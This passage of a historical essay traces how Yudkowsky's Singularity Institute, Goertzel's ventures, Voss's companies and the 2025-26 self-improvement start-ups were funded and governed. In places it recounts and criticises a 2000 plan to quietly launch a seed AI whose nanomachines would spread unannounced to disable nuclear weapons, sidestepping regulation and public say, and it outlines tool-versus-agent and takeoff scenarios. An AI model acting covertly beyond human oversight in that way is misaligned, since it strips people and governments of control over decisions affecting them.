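- Departing staff could take internal records with them, such as lists of contacts at foundations. For information that was open to abuse, ten or more of them might have to ask together.

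If the board interfered, the engineers could then threaten to take their code and leave. Yudkowsky did not expect leaving to be easy, because the old institute would keep its reputation and web address, and the new one would need at least one major funder, especially if it had to rent a supercomputer. But he thought the threat would at least limit how bad things could get. He also expected the published accounts to bring in donations, because people would find it easier to trust a project if they could see what it had and what it lacked.

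The need for a major funder weakens this design. If a few rich donors supply most of the money, the engineers can leave only if one of those donors backs them, so the final decision rests with the sort of people he expected to lose their nerve. The design also relied on open source. After the institute turned to a private team, staff who resigned could no longer count on taking the code with them.

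A more basic objection is that the plan gave the public no say in a project that, if it succeeded, would transform the lives of billions of people who had never heard of it. Yudkowsky thought it might be best if the Singularity never became a public issue at all, though he wanted it to be easy for ordinary people to send small donations, since "It's Their Planet Too". The plan also discussed how the project might oppose or avoid regulation if governments became hostile.

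Part of his defence is reasonable. Any vote needs somebody to decide who takes part and what the options are, and voters who do not understand a design may insist on a rule that makes it more dangerous. But although an engineer can help predict what an AI with a certain goal would do, engineering knowledge cannot settle whether an AI should stop adults from taking fatal risks, because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about that. Understanding a machine also does not make someone a fair judge of other people's interests.

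The plan's best excuse was lack of time. If nanotechnological war had been ten years away, a long public debate might have led to more deaths than it prevented. The war did not come, so there would have been time for that debate. Yudkowsky later partly addressed the objection. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to about May 2004. The paper proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Everyone's wishes would count in the AI's goals, but the builders would still decide when to switch it on.

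### What the institute raised and what it did

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky incorporated the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced on 8 April that the institute had become a public charity and could accept tax-deductible gifts. A longer version of the announcement, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gives the institute's long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI. Individuals turned out to be a better source of money than foundations at first. Timelines quotes an early description of the institute as "funded solely by individual donors".

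Flare, a programming language, was the only step in Yudkowsky's technical plan that the institute formally attempted. The institute launched Flare on 23 July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, obtained the address flare.org that December, and cancelled the project in 2003. It therefore lacked the early success Yudkowsky had wanted, which later counted against it with donors.

The institute also lacked a leader. In the plan, Yudkowsky had been "extremely reluctant" to act as founder, because he lacked the personality for it and wanted to work on AI. He advertised for somebody with drive, charisma and a talent for organisation. In April 2003 he was still telling the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". It found a director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. Two months later, Emerson (2004) was promoting a challenge grant in the institute's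 bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*. In a challenge grant, a donor offers money on condition that others give too.

In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. At the end of that year the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000. The institute reached the full amount by the deadline, 19 February 2006. Thiel joined its board of advisors that month, and he and his foundation remained important donors until 2015. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, an annual conference that became its main public event.

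Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader deciding whether to donate, went through the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), he wrote that he had wrongly expected a broad base of small donors. In 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants in its early years and by salary from 2006. Reinhart thought it managed its money well on the whole and decided to give, although its reserves would not have covered a year's spending.

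The returns also recorded a theft of $118,803 in 2009, equal to almost a fifth of that year's receipts. According to Timelines, two former employees had taken the money, and Amy Willey Labenz, an intern who later became chief operating officer, discovered the loss. In 2000 Yudkowsky, whose plan guarded against a board that interfered too much, had complained of an "astonishingly medieval" bias in the laws that restrict how many directors may be employees. Such laws exist partly so that people who are not on the payroll watch the money, and the institute had too little of that supervision.

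The figures from 2010 onwards come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database of tax returns, and are in millions of dollars:

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
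| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

The institute therefore took in far more than Yudkowsky wanted for a start, but less than he thought would finish the job. Its income over these fifteen years totaled about $65 million, and his last stage began at $100 million. If the stages were yearly budgets, the institute's income reached the $10 million level only in 2021, and it never spent that much in a year.

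He was right about who would give. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the institute's successor, counts 4,488 donors since 2000 in its *Transparency and Financials*. A few large donors dominate the totals, and several of them made their fortunes in cryptocurrency. Two gifts from cryptocurrency donors, together worth about $20 million, made up most of its 2021 income. The larger gift came with a spending limit of $2.5 million a year until 2024, so even an individual's money could be "non-optimable".

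The Singularity Institute took much longer to keep its promise of open books. Its tax returns were public anyway, and Reinhart got his copies from outside databases. The *Strategic Plan* (2011) still included plans to publish the returns, audited accounts and a conflict-of-interest policy, and to name the board members on the website. The transparency page now has returns for every year from 2000 to 2022, accountants' reviews from 2012 and full audits from 2016.

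### GiveWell's doubts

GiveWell recommends charities to donors based on evidence that they work. According to its blog post *Singularity Summit*, people had asked GiveWell several times for its opinion of the institute. In February 2011, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute and wrote up the conversation.

They told him that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and was turning his essays on rationality into books. Others were trying to publish academic papers or running a programme for visiting fellows. The institute had no immediate plans for more money. With the right theory and team, a project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, but the institute was still laying the groundwork.

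Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's most controversial premises, including the danger of an unfriendly AI, but he doubted that its people could do anything about that danger. He saw few impressive achievements, by which he meant things that many have tried to do and few have managed. He did not think the mission required patents, successful products or well-regarded papers, but he thought people with rare insight should be able to produce some, and that trying would hold them to a standard other than their own intuition. The staff replied that the institute had often changed direction. They said Flare could have become an impressive achievement, but Yudkowsky had decided that it was "the wrong problem to be solving".

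Karnofsky suggested developing something useful and harmless, such as software for speech recognition or translation. The staff answered that knowledge generally useful for building AI could hasten the arrival of an unfriendly one. He was sceptical, but their concern was reasonable. In 2017, researchers working on machine translation introduced the design behind today's language models, so a field that seems harmless may not stay harmless. But the institute's caution also left outsiders with almost nothing to judge its ability by. Under its 2000 plan, useful software for programmers would have served as evidence of progress.

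One argument for giving rested on Bostrom's estimate that human extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that figure, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would be worth 10,000 lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹²), and hardly any ordinary charity could match that. This takes Yudkowsky's rule about shifting the odds to its extreme. Karnofsky called such reasoning "Pascal's Mugging" and refused to act on it, because anyone can justify almost any project by promising a large enough reward. The institute's staff said they did not rely on it either, so they had to show that their chance of success was more than tiny. Karnofsky found the evidence for this lacking.

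Karnofsky (2012) explained at length on LessWrong in May why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought any powerful AI designed to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because a mistake in the goal or in the AI's beliefs could be catastrophic. He preferred a "tool" that works out an answer, displays it and leaves people to act, as mapping software does with a route. He also asked whether the institute was the kind of organisation donors should bet on.

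Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, had read a draft. He agreed that the complaints were "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or ones that the institute had not yet answered clearly. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser conceded less on the technical questions. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but thought that an unfriendly AI was almost certain if nobody tried to build a friendly one. He and Yudkowsky also argued that designing a safe tool would require much the same expertise as designing a safe agent.

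A tool may be safer than an agent, but its owner has a strong incentive to turn it into an agent. In the discussion under the essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one system administrator wrote that once one of his programs gave reliable answers, he usually let it act on them with as little human input as possible. Language models have also moved from answering questions to running commands and editing files.

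In an exchange about the institute's management, Muehlhauser wrote that he had solved most problems by reading what experts advised, consulting people with experience and following their advice. When he telephoned the institute's advisors, most of them told him, "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!" Yudkowsky wrote, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization". He added that he had known this, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. He maintained that the recent improvements had needed more money than the institute had brought in during earlier years. Muehlhauser doubted this because many of the improvements cost very little.

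Another reader asked whether an institute that had neglected the basics of running a charity, which any introductory book covers, might also have neglected the basics of AI when it disagreed with most researchers in the field. This is a reason for donors to be cautious, but poor bookkeeping does not make an argument about self-improving machines false. A contributor with experience of the Wikimedia charities added that many nonprofits take years to grow from a group of enthusiasts into a professional organisation.

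Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, gave the organisation $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its technical research. A year later it awarded $3.75 million over three years. One reason it gave was that a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding had reviewed one of the organisation's papers very positively. In 2011 Karnofsky had asked for this kind of evidence that respected outsiders found the work impressive. With further awards in 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy's grants came to about $14 million, including a contribution from another donor.

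### From building a seed AI to opposing one

American charities state their main purpose on their tax returns. Timelines records four versions:

- **2000 to 2006:** "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".
- **2007 to 2009:** "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to support research and a community of researchers.
- **2010 to 2012:** "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", to support research, and to improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology.
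- **2013 to 2015:** "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". The means were research, publicity, advice and, "as necessary", building such an intelligence.

In the first version of its mission, the institute would build the AI itself. In the third it would develop the theory, and in the fourth someone else might build the AI. The returns recorded these changes after they had happened. The strategic plan of August 2011 already gave the mission in nearly the same words as the return for 2013. Safety had been part of the purpose since the first return.

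Yudkowsky made the change mainly because he realised, sometime between 2000 and 2003, that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Building one quickly, which had seemed the best way to protect people, might instead kill everyone. He did not immediately give up the idea of building one, and in 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they still wanted to assemble a team to build a Friendly AI once the theory was ready.

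In 2008 the institute gave a grant to OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build a general AI, but it then gave such work less emphasis. In December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit. The institute became MIRI in January 2013, and that April Muehlhauser announced that it would do less publicity and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. In 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping most of its research private by default, a major departure from the open organisation described in the plan. Two years later it reported that its newer research had progressed slowly and that it needed to change course.

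Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. According to Timelines, MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 aims to persuade the major powers to stop developing the most advanced AI systems. The researchers working on the mathematical theory of agents left that June to continue independently. The plan had provided for a similar exit in a dispute over a finished AI, but these researchers left because the organisation had changed its priorities. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, took the case to the public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asking governments to decide a question that in 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted to leave to engineers.

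## Companies, open projects and investors as other routes

In 2000, when Yudkowsky rejected venture capital, Ben Goertzel was using it to build a thinking machine at his company, Webmind. After Webmind failed, he tried contract work, then an open-source project, and eventually selling a cryptocurrency. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur with much the same aim, started with private money and later funded his research through a business that automated telephone calls. These efforts cost little compared with those of the companies that set out in 2025 and 2026 to build self-improving AI.

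### Webmind

Goertzel's company began in August 1997 as Intelligenesis Corporation, with the aim of creating and selling the first truly intelligent computer program. Goertzel (2001) wrote its history in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* a week after it closed. The first money, enough for about three months, came in early 1998 from the family of Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst who was one of the six founders and the first chief executive. The founders planned to support themselves by using pieces of the unfinished AI to predict financial markets.

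Webmind never had much money to spare. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* attracted wealthy readers, whose investments lasted about half a year. A friend's loan then kept the company running until a small venture capital firm in Chicago invested in early 1999. More than once, the money reached the bank only a couple of hours before the pay cheques went out. One of the Chicago partners recommended Webmind to people as a "cocktail party investment". He told them they could at least say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle" if the founders failed. In mid-1999 Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange trading at the bank UBS, became chief executive and invested a substantial sum of his own money.

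The market predictor did not sell. The technology reporter John Rogers reported the company's claim that its software raised the share of winning trades from an average of 57% to about 84%. Goertzel found it almost impossible to convince anyone, because the field was full of frauds and clever people who had fooled themselves. A buyer might also have wondered why anyone who could predict markets that well would sell the software instead of trading with it. The company eventually set up a small fund to trade with the predictor, but by then it had moved on to software that sorted documents into categories and had found a few customers for it.

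At its largest the company had 130 employees, 60 of them in Brazil, and about 45 or 50 people worked on the AI. They rewrote the AI's core from scratch in 1999 and 2000. At the start of 2001 they finished version 0.5, the first with all the parts working together, in more than 750,000 lines of the programming language Java. It had hundreds of settings that affected one another. It was supposed to become intelligent by being taught, but it ran hundreds of times too slowly for that. One of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most important parts in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language, when the company ran out of money.

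In the summer of 2000, an overseas media company agreed to invest in Webmind Inc. It withdrew after eight months of negotiation, in the middle of arranging the bank transfer, according to Webmind's bankruptcy notice. A replacement round fell through after news broke of a minor scandal involving one of the investors. Webmind, which had owned the source code throughout, closed on 2 April 2001. Several dozen of the AI staff kept working unpaid while Goertzel looked for money to start a successor (Goertzel, 2001). By June about a dozen of them had a new plan. Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001) proposed using what they had learned about AI to "dominate the market" for software that analyses gene and protein data.

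Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor marketing and, above all, the lack of an attractive product made from parts of the AI. He wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start, as designers of new chips sometimes do, because researchers cannot promise that every step will pay. He also pointed out that Lenat's company, Cycorp, had survived on a project that began in 1984 and had produced little, so slow progress need not bankrupt a company. His explanation of the bankruptcy is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether the AI would have worked with more money, because the program never became fast enough for anyone to find out.

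### Novamente and Adaptive AI

Goertzel's next company, Novamente, supported itself mostly through work for customers. A biographical page, *Ben Goertzel*, describes applications that answered questions in ordinary language, and a sister company, Biomind, that licensed software for analysing biological data to the Centers for Disease Control and a branch of the National Institutes of Health. The contracts kept the developers together but also determined what they built. Goertzel (2010), in *what would it take to move rapidly*, estimated that about 40% of his design for a general AI existed as working code, and remarked that 40% of a brain does not give you 40% of what a brain can do. Apart from the basic infrastructure, his colleagues had mostly written the parts that Novamente's customers could use.

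Voss had a similar experience. He founded Adaptive AI in 2001, according to Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, and completed a first general-purpose engine in 2008. That year he started a company, Smart Action, to sell the technology. Sales supported his view that the approach worked, but the staff spent their time on individual customers' problems, and "our AGI research was essentially halted," he said. In 2014 he formed another company, AGI Innovations, to resume the research, and it raised $4 million. It began with a 30-month project to combine the earlier results in a new engine. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss* lists him as head of both AGI Innovations and a later company, Aigo.ai.

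Voss explained in Emerj's *commercial agi is a catch 22* that it is always quicker and cheaper to write human knowledge into a program by hand than to have the program acquire it. A company with customers waiting will therefore keep writing the knowledge in by hand, and its AI will get narrower. Voss proposed that the narrow business pay for a separate research company.

Yudkowsky had expected business to have the opposite effect, with companies' modules making Aicore more general. In his plan, customers would do their own specialised work and donors would pay the core team, an arrangement that might have protected the team. Novamente had no such team, and Voss had to set one up after the research had stopped.

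### OpenCog and SingularityNET

In 2008 Goertzel gave up control of the code. Novamente donated a large body of software and designs from 2001 to 2007, and the Singularity Institute made the grant that founded OpenCog as an open-source project. That summer Google's Summer of Code, which pays people to contribute to open-source software, funded eleven interns to work on it.

The institute was an odd sponsor, since it had decided eight years earlier to build its own seed AI in private. But Goertzel had been its director of research since 2007, tasked with running a programme separate from Yudkowsky's, and the two did not work closely together. Timelines reports that Goertzel directed only OpenCog work there. The institute lost interest in OpenCog after its executive director, Tyler Emerson, left in early 2009, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

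OpenCog survived this because it was open, so its developers could carry on without the institute's permission, as Yudkowsky had once wanted his own engineers to be able to do. They still needed funding. In 2010 Goertzel expected to have enough money for a handful of full-time staff for two years. Students at Xiamen University in China were also using OpenCog to control robots. He thought volunteers might conceivably finish the project without any funding, but that this would be especially hard.

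A reader of Goertzel's 2010 post was "quite glad" that he lacked the money, because nobody yet knew how to make such an AI Friendly. Goertzel replied that theory would not solve that problem unless people also built AI systems and experimented with them. He suspected that without an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity, some other technology would ruin it first.

His largest sum came from a different kind of investor, people who bought digital tokens. In December 2017 SingularityNET, a new organisation he led, sold about $36 million of them in roughly a minute. The tokens were a currency for an online marketplace where anyone could offer AI programs for hire, so buyers were betting that demand for the currency would grow. In 2024 SingularityNET joined two other cryptocurrency projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in an alliance with a shared token. Ocean left the alliance in October 2025.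 SingularityNET also supported Hyperon, a rewritten and still open-source version of OpenCog, but by December 2026 Hyperon had not produced a human-level AI.

### The pitch for a modest sum

For most of this period Goertzel told potential funders that he had a design that would work, and that he could build it with a sum that was "pocket change" to many rich people. He itemised the sum in 2010. Ten people would work on the AI, five on making it run efficiently across many machines, five on building a robot and five on building a virtual world. Support staff and managers would bring the team to 33. At an average of $130,000 each, they would cost about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office.

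He expected the team to build an "AGI toddler" in about five years, though he allowed that it might take as few as three or as many as eight. The toddler would be a robot or an animated character that people could teach and study, and later versions would be more mature. At five years, the total was $25 million, or between $10 million and $13 million if most of the work took place somewhere cheaper, such as Brazil or China. Soon after OpenCog began, he had given a higher estimate of $10 million a year for a decade, and a minimum of $1.5 million a year if the developers were careful and lucky.

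Part of the pitch was that hardly anyone else was trying. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) quotes an estimate by Voss that 80% of people in AI do not believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% think a machine could not have it, at least for a very long time. Of those who remain, 80% work on narrower problems because the results come faster, and 80% of the people still left have the wrong ideas. If Voss was right, only one AI researcher in 625 was on a promising path (0.2⁴ = 0.0016), and nearly all of those researchers lacked money. A donor might find this encouraging, since a small gift would make a large difference, but the other researchers could equally have stayed away because they had noticed a difficulty.

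Goertzel's dates moved as the years passed:

- In October 2000, in an excerpt from a forthcoming book that Brian Atkins forwarded to another mailing list, he thought his programs might rewrite their own code in "a decade or so".
- In April 2001, with Webmind bankrupt, he wrote that new funding would get him a first complete version in 9 to 24 months and one that rewrote itself a couple of years later. The faster C code had raised his hopes, but he was also looking for investors.
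- In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported him saying three years later that there were seven years left, though the ten had been on condition that people really tried.
- In 2018 the World Economic Forum (2018) published a list of researchers' guesses, some of them jokes. His was 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday.
- In 2020 he thought his company could "fairly likely" reach human level in five to seven years with reasonable funding, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020).

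Because Goertzel's serious forecasts depended on money he mostly did not get, none of them is strictly false. They are also very hard to test, since a missed date can always be blamed on inadequate funding. He once said that an error of a factor of five in his estimates would not trouble him much, but a factor of ten would make him consider a different approach. At that time he expected human-level AI in three to ten years, given the money, so on his own terms that period had barely begun.

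Two cases partly test the pitch. Webmind's AI team was larger than the one he asked for in 2010, though it did not have five years, and he could reply that the design had improved since Webmind and left far less of the code to guesswork. SingularityNET later raised more than the full $25 million, but it spent money on a marketplace as well as on AI research, so it was not the concentrated project he had described either. Neither case disproves the pitch, but both make a shortage of money less convincing as the whole explanation.

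The budget may be the best evidence that he misjudged the problem. Salaries and related costs took 86% of it, which left at most $700,000 a year for computers. The methods that later gave AI broad abilities needed far more computing power than he had planned for. A cheaper method may still exist, but he had assumed that the scarce resource was programmers who understood his design.

### The start-ups of 2025 and 2026

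Investors now pay for computing power on that larger scale, and some of them do it expressly for recursive self-improvement. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an October survey of the field, counted more than $3 billion in half a year and more than $5 billion since January. The largest sums went to people who had left big laboratories:

- **Ineffable Intelligence** raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Its founder, David Silver, was a central figure in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The British government's Sovereign AI fund was among the investors.
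- **Discovery Loop**, which Jeff Dean co-founded after leaving his post as Google DeepMind's chief scientist, raised about $1 billion. It then began looking for more at a valuation of $50 billion.
- **Recursive Superintelligence** raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, with Nvidia and AMD, both chipmakers, among its backers. Its founders include Richard Socher, Yuandong Tian and Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.
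- **Mirendil** raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion in June. The venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins led the round, and Nvidia joined it. Three months later it was discussing a valuation of $5 billion.

Huxiu also lists Ricursive Intelligence, whose founders led Google's work on designing chips with AI, as well as Inherent and Core Automation. Chinese start-ups have raised much less, and government funds play a larger part in them. An assistant professor at Tsinghua University started Chaoyan (超衍智能) in June 2026, and it raised nearly 400 million yuan (under $60 million) within about three months. The Shanghai Future Industry Fund has invested in Chaoyan and two of its rivals. The search company Baidu took a stake in one of those rivals in a deal worth a billion yuan.

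Recursive's spending is almost the reverse of Goertzel's budget. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reports that the company had about 25 employees and committed 63% of its money to a single contract for Amazon's computers. Socher described the company's approach as "less about headcount and more about agent count". Its system proposes a change, runs an experiment, checks the result and chooses the next one.

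Investors told Huxiu that training larger models on more data was bringing smaller gains than before, and that self-improvement might be the next source of growth. They also argued that if an AI can do research on AI, the research may itself be the product, not just a cost before there is one. According to Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, the big laboratories use AI to speed up their own research but forbid customers to use their models to do the same. Mirendil has the more ordinary plan of selling that ability to others, such as a university biology department with no machine learning specialists.

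Clune told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that there was a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. Giving odds is more careful than predicting a single date. But Recursive's investors may not profit even if self-improving AI arrives in that time, because another developer may well build it first. Huxiu names eleven start-ups in the field, and the big laboratories are working on the same problem with more computing power.

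Schlak also interviewed Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford. Yang thought the main obstacle was verification. If an AI cannot tell whether its change was an improvement, the loop may stop after one round. More computers alone will not remove this obstacle, since they produce more candidates to check. Huxiu reported that, as of October, no company had got the whole loop working and Recursive had not yet published a result that outsiders could verify.

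These companies mostly keep their methods to themselves. Recursive's founders were guarded about how their system works, although Clune and his colleagues had published the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine as academics. Mirendil's plan would widen access to self-improving tools without opening the code. Huxiu mentions no release of code by any of the start-ups, but most of them are so new that they may have little to release. The one clear release it reports came from Xiaomi, an established manufacturer, which released its MiMo-V2.6 models openly in September and called them a key step towards recursive self-improvement.

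### Comparing the routes

| Route | Money | Who controlled the code | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind | Private investors and venture capital | The company | An AI too slow to teach, and bankruptcy in 2001 |
| Novamente | Contracts | The company, until it gave code to OpenCog | Applications, and part of a general design |
| Adaptive AI | Private money, then sales | The company | A first engine in 2008, after which sales displaced the research |
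| OpenCog | A grant, Google's interns and small contracts | Anyone | A framework that outlived its first sponsor |
| SingularityNET | $36 million in tokens | Mostly open | A marketplace, and support for Hyperon |
| Start-ups of 2025 and 2026 | More than $5 billion in 2026 | The companies | No complete loop by October 2026 |

The table contains too few cases to show which form of organisation works best, and the cases are not independent, since Goertzel led four of the first five routes. Most of what is known about them comes from him and Voss, who both had reason to blame customers or funders before their own designs. Someone who had left Webmind because he thought the AI was hopeless might have written a different history.

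The two founders' complaint about customers is still fairly believable. They had different designs but reported the same pressure, and Voss made the unflattering admission that his research had stopped while he had a product to sell. OpenCog is also decent evidence that an open licence can protect a project from a sponsor who loses interest, but it provides little evidence about whether openness speeds up the work, since nobody ran a closed version with the same budget.

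Goertzel's career allows a rough comparison of these routes. In 2010 he described his design as the one he had been refining since about 1996. By then he had pursued it through a company with investors, a company with customers and an open-source project. None of them built the thinking machine, so changing the form of organisation was not enough to make the design succeed. He blamed a lack of money each time, but his critics could blame the design. The new start-ups have far more money, so if they also fail, their founders will find it harder to blame a lack of funding.

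## The written argument over open source and a single organisation

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called for an open-source AI mainly so that more people would work on it. He argued that each bright idea takes up more of a closed team's own time and money, while a bright enough idea brings new programmers to an open project. He had learned this partly from Eric Raymond, whose essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* explained why Linux had succeeded. Raymond had noticed that users of open code suggest better designs as well as finding bugs, and Yudkowsky thought that building a mind would take all the intelligence he could recruit.

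### An open core and a quiet launch

Yudkowsky expected many programmers to join because an open-source AI sounded exciting, but he did not want to rely on that, so he wanted companies to have a reason to help too. He compared Aicore to the standards underneath the Web, which a few people wrote and millions then used to publish pages. Companies would write modules for Aicore because it made their own programming cheaper. By his figure, computing made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a partial saving would be worth a lot. He called this "mundane AI" and preferred it to promising a machine that could replace human experts, since AI companies had often made that promise to investors and failed to keep it.

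Yudkowsky thought only the projects that led directly to the Singularity had to be open, so a company could sell a teaching program built on Aicore as closed software. Elisson, the seed AI itself, might need a centralised effort. He had dropped the idea of running the final program on many people's computers over the internet, mainly because something so public would attract regulation or protest. Instead, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer. If the AI then invented nanotechnology, tiny machines would spread unannounced until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons. Few of the outsiders who might have helped write the code would have known when the institute was about to run it.

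Open development would also make the project hard to control. Contributors might disagree about how minds work, software companies might add features that ran only on their own versions, and users might refuse to move on to Aicore Two and Three. Yudkowsky thought that programmers would fork the code if the institute tried to impose its decisions. He hoped to keep them by doing better technical work, and by making the design so modular that the institute could absorb whatever a rival added. "An open architecture lets you grab it back," he wrote. This might work against a company that wanted customers, but it would not stop somebody who wanted to run the AI with different goals and didn't care whether anyone else used that version.

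### A licence against patents

Yudkowsky worried more about patents than about forks. An American patent lasts twenty years, so a patent on an algorithm that every AI needed would outlast his 2010 deadline. He imagined a company that discovers a new algorithm while writing a vision module for Aicore. If nobody could write such a module without that algorithm, the company could use a patent to keep vision out of the free version of Aicore and perhaps out of Elisson. Most open-source licences of the time would not have helped much, because they dealt with copyright. Copyright protects the text of a program, whereas a patent also covers people who work out the same method for themselves.

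Yudkowsky's solution was a licence he called "patentleft", after "copyleft", the practice of using copyright to keep code free. Anyone who developed a module that depended on Aicore would give open-source projects permission to use any patent on it, even if the module was closed and the developer contributed no code. The developer could still keep the algorithm secret and make Aicore's programmers reinvent it, but couldn't sue them once they had. Yudkowsky considered this a fair exchange for the ideas he was giving away.

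He was not sure the licence would work, or whether the institute would have to patent Aicore first to give it legal force. If it failed, programmers abroad could write the forbidden modules anonymously and the installer could download them from Chinese or Russian servers. He admitted that users might still be liable. The licence also could not bind anyone who did not use Aicore, so a company that discovered the vital algorithm independently would owe the project nothing. Later open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 in 2004, included patent clauses, but these mostly cover patents held by people who contribute code.

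### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

By the spring of 2001 the Singularity Institute had chosen a private team, and subscribers to the SL4 list were debating whether a seed AI should be open source. On the Extropians list, Adrian Tymes urged Yudkowsky to publish notes detailed enough for someone else to build the system. Tymes thought that one person working alone would never finish, and that people who keep a design in their heads can fool themselves about how complete it is. He had once posted a calculator for plasma engines and only afterwards noticed a mistake in it, which as far as he knew nobody else had found. His example supports writing ideas out for others to read, but not necessarily giving them the finished program.

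That July another subscriber asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where programmers shared open-source work. Yudkowsky replied that it might open some of its tools, but that the AI itself was unsuitable for three reasons:

1. Open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux was not the first version of Unix, the operating system it imitated.
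2. An open project needs a running program that does something interesting before volunteers will join. A general intelligence might need a huge amount of code before it could do anything at all.
3. Volunteers work at a distance and only roughly in step. An AI, especially at the beginning, would probably need a very close team.

These are all reasons to think that open development would be slow or would never get started. None of them concerns safety, even though Yudkowsky had just written *Creating Friendly AI*. The reasons weaken as the work advances, and the first two no longer apply once a team understands its AI and has it running. A safety objection becomes stronger at that point, because the code is now worth stealing or misusing. The 2001 message therefore explains why the institute wanted to start in private, but not why it should stay private.

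The subscriber who had asked, signing as Reason, answered each point the same day. He argued that any software project, open or not, fails without a clear plan, and that a half-finished tool or incomplete framework is enough to attract programmers. A small team might have to design the framework, he wrote, but in every project he had seen, at least 80% of the programming time went on completing things that somebody had already specified. He suggested that the institute design the framework, publish it and see who turned up.

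Yudkowsky did not think a mind would divide into separable parts. He expected the problem to grow as the team worked on it, and thought everyone involved would need deep understanding and constant creativity. If some part did turn out to be separable, a part-time volunteer could write it as a member of the closed project.

Neither Reason nor Yudkowsky had evidence from a working AI. OpenCog later tried something close to Reason's proposal, but neither it nor the institute's closed team produced a human-level AI. Today's industry resembles Yudkowsky's compromise in one respect, since companies that keep their best models private often build them with open-source tools.

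### How hard a seed would be to build

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, approached the question more systematically on the Extropians list in August 2003. He asked whether an AI could take off by improving itself, whether building one would require passing a high threshold of complexity, and how powerful people would believe it to be. Each question had two possible answers, which gave him eight scenarios.

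In four of them rapid self-improvement is impossible because intelligence is too messy. AI then advances gradually, needs a broad base of research, or gets nowhere without an enormous push. In the other four a takeoff can happen, and the first project to succeed may win everything. What governments would do about it depends on what they believe:

| | A small group could write a seed | Only a huge project could |
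|---|---|---|
| **Governments think AI would be very powerful** | They treat private AI research like homemade biological weapons, with "marines kicking in doors" | They back one large project and discourage its rivals |
| **Governments do not** | Anyone can work undisturbed, and somebody may launch something dangerous | No government pays for a project large enough |

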